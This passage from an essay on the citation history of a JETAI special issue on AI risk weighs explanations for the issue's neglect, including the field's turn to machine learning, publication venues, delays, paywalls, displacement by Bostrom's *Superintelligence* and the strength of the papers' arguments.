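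The remedies differed as well. Amodei and colleagues admired a project that had formally verified the United States' aircraft collision avoidance system, the kind of proof Omohundro wanted for the first powerful AIs, but they pointed out that formal verification is often infeasible for modern machine learning. Someone working on neural networks in 2016 could agree with everything Omohundro wrote about chess robots and still find little in his paper to use.

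The wider literature moved in the same direction. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase since 2015. The most common technical keyword was "machine learning", with 3,052 papers, compared with 636 for "knowledge based systems". Juric and colleagues also counted papers on fairness, privacy and explaining ordinary AI decisions, so these numbers overstate the shift in research on AGI. The JETAI papers came out just before this growth, so later authors had many newer papers to cite instead. But age alone did not stop people from citing a paper, since Everitt and colleagues cite Good's article from the 1960s.

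The turn to machine learning explains the omissions in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* much better than those in the review by Everitt and colleagues, who wrote about AGI and cited plenty of abstract work on ideal agents, including Hibbard's. The review omits Potapov and Rodionov's paper on AIXI, which is hard to explain by a shift in subject because Hutter, a co-author of the review, had invented AIXI.

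### Were the papers in the wrong place?

Computer scientists often publish at conferences, where papers come out faster than in most journals. In Juric and colleagues' sample, 47.7% of the documents were conference papers and 39.9% were journal articles. The sample leaves out much AI safety research because, as Juric and colleagues point out, many interesting ideas appear only in preprints, blogs or even blog comments. They thought this made it harder to share ideas and easier to reinvent them.

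*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on trained systems that develop goals of their own, is an example of the habit. Entries 25 to 32 in its bibliography include two online posts by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and only one journal article, a 1997 paper on game theory. A researcher who follows forums and preprints might never look through an issue of JETAI.

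A good paper can be cited in important work even if it appeared in an obscure journal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 1998 article by the roboticist Hans Moravec from the Journal of Evolution and Technology, which is not a central outlet for machine learning. Juric and colleagues list eight general surveys of AI safety, including Yampolskiy and Fox's paper in Topoi, a philosophy journal, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's in Physica Scripta, a physics journal.

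The special-issue format does not explain the neglect either. Bostrom's 2012 paper also appeared in a special issue edited by Müller, and it was also a philosophical paper without experiments. Its journal, Minds and Machines, may have been a somewhat better place for it than JETAI. Juric and colleagues rank Minds and Machines fourth for AI ethics, with 16 papers, while JETAI is not among their leading journals for either ethics or technical safety. But 16 papers in 35 years suggests a small audience, so the papers themselves probably explain most of the difference in attention.

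### Did delays and paywalls matter?

Omohundro posted his preprint on 26 February 2013, more than 13 months before JETAI put the paper online, and the paper by Armstrong and colleagues came out a year after it was accepted. Both therefore reached most readers in the same year as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a much longer work on the subject. If they had appeared in 2013, as the conference organisers expected, they would have been published before the book.

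Delay can also cause citations to be missed. Omohundro's preprint page gives the expected year of publication, 2013, and the issue's original title. A reference copied from that page would not quite match the published paper, so an automatic count might miss it. The 2016 book could divide citations further, since it gave readers another version of the nine papers to cite. These problems affect citation counts more than the comparison of reference lists, where a reader can recognise an earlier version.

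Paywalls probably reduced the number of readers, although the paper by Armstrong and colleagues had more readers than the publisher's figure because a free copy was available. But free access did little for citations of the JETAI papers. In June 2015, Omohundro's paper, which was free on the journal's own site, had two citations. Sandberg's paper, which had a free draft online, and Potapov and Rodionov's, which had a preprint, had one each. Hibbard also posted his paper for free, in November 2011, and Everitt and colleagues cite it. Free access may help a paper that researchers already want to use.

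### One book, and older versions of the same ideas

Amodei and colleagues mentioned people's concerns about the long-term effects of AI, especially superintelligence, in a single sentence with two references, one of them Bostrom's 2014 book. A book that covers a whole subject is convenient to cite because one reference can replace citations to dozens of papers.

The book seems to have displaced Bostrom's own article as well. Amodei and colleagues, McLean and colleagues, and Barrett and Baum all cite *Superintelligence* but not "The Superintelligent Will", while Everitt and colleagues cite both. If researchers cited the book in place of his best-known article on the subject, they could easily have done the same with less famous papers in JETAI. The reference lists can't show what these researchers would have cited without the book, but displacement by the book is one of the better-supported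 explanations.

It does not cover Omohundro's case, for which there is more direct evidence. He had already published the central idea of his 2014 JETAI paper in "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008, and had presented related material at a conference in 2007. Everitt and colleagues cite both of those but not the 2014 version, as authors usually credit an idea to the place where it first appeared. The 2014 paper added the argument from military and economic competition, the ranking of harmful systems and the scaffolding strategy, but a writer who only wanted to mention the drives didn't need these additions. Barrett and Baum, who had more use for the details, cite the 2008 paper, a 2012 chapter and the JETAI paper.

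The same practice puts survey papers at a disadvantage. Yampolskiy's paper on wireheading discusses solutions by Dewey, Hibbard and others, and a reader building on one of those would naturally cite its inventor. Amodei and colleagues cite Dewey's 2011 paper on learning values, and Everitt and colleagues cite Hibbard's. Surveys can still be cited often if they become the standard summary of a subject, as Sotala and Yampolskiy's did. Brundage's paper may have benefited from this too, because it gathers the main objections to machine ethics in one place.

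### Were the arguments too weak?

Some of the arguments in the issue have serious gaps, including Kornai's argument for machine morality and Yampolskiy's argument against rational restraint. Researchers may have read such papers, noticed the gaps and not cited them.

But the weaker papers in this issue were not reliably cited less. In June 2015, Kornai's paper had as many citations as Omohundro's and more than the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which had the best data in the issue. Amodei and colleagues also left out the Armstrong paper, though they had little reason to cite a study of past predictions in a paper about accidents in machine learning. People also cite weak arguments to refute them. If the papers had provoked strong disagreement, as Chalmers' article did in 2010, their faults might have brought them more attention.

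How easily others could build on a paper may have affected its citations more than whether it was right. Bostrom named his two theses and stated them so briefly that a critic could attack one in a single article. Hibbard supplied definitions and formulas, which Everitt and Hutter could adapt to their own mathematical agents. Goertzel argued informally about a particular design, GOLEM, so another researcher would have had to adopt that architecture or complete the missing proof before adding to his argument.

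This explanation, like the others, fits Potapov and Rodionov's paper least well. They used the same mathematical framework as Everitt and Hutter, ran experiments that others could repeat, and made the paper free to read. But the publisher had recorded only 97 views by June 2015, and they were not part of the Oxford and MIRI circle, whose members regularly cited one another. Quite possibly, the people best able to use their work never came across it.
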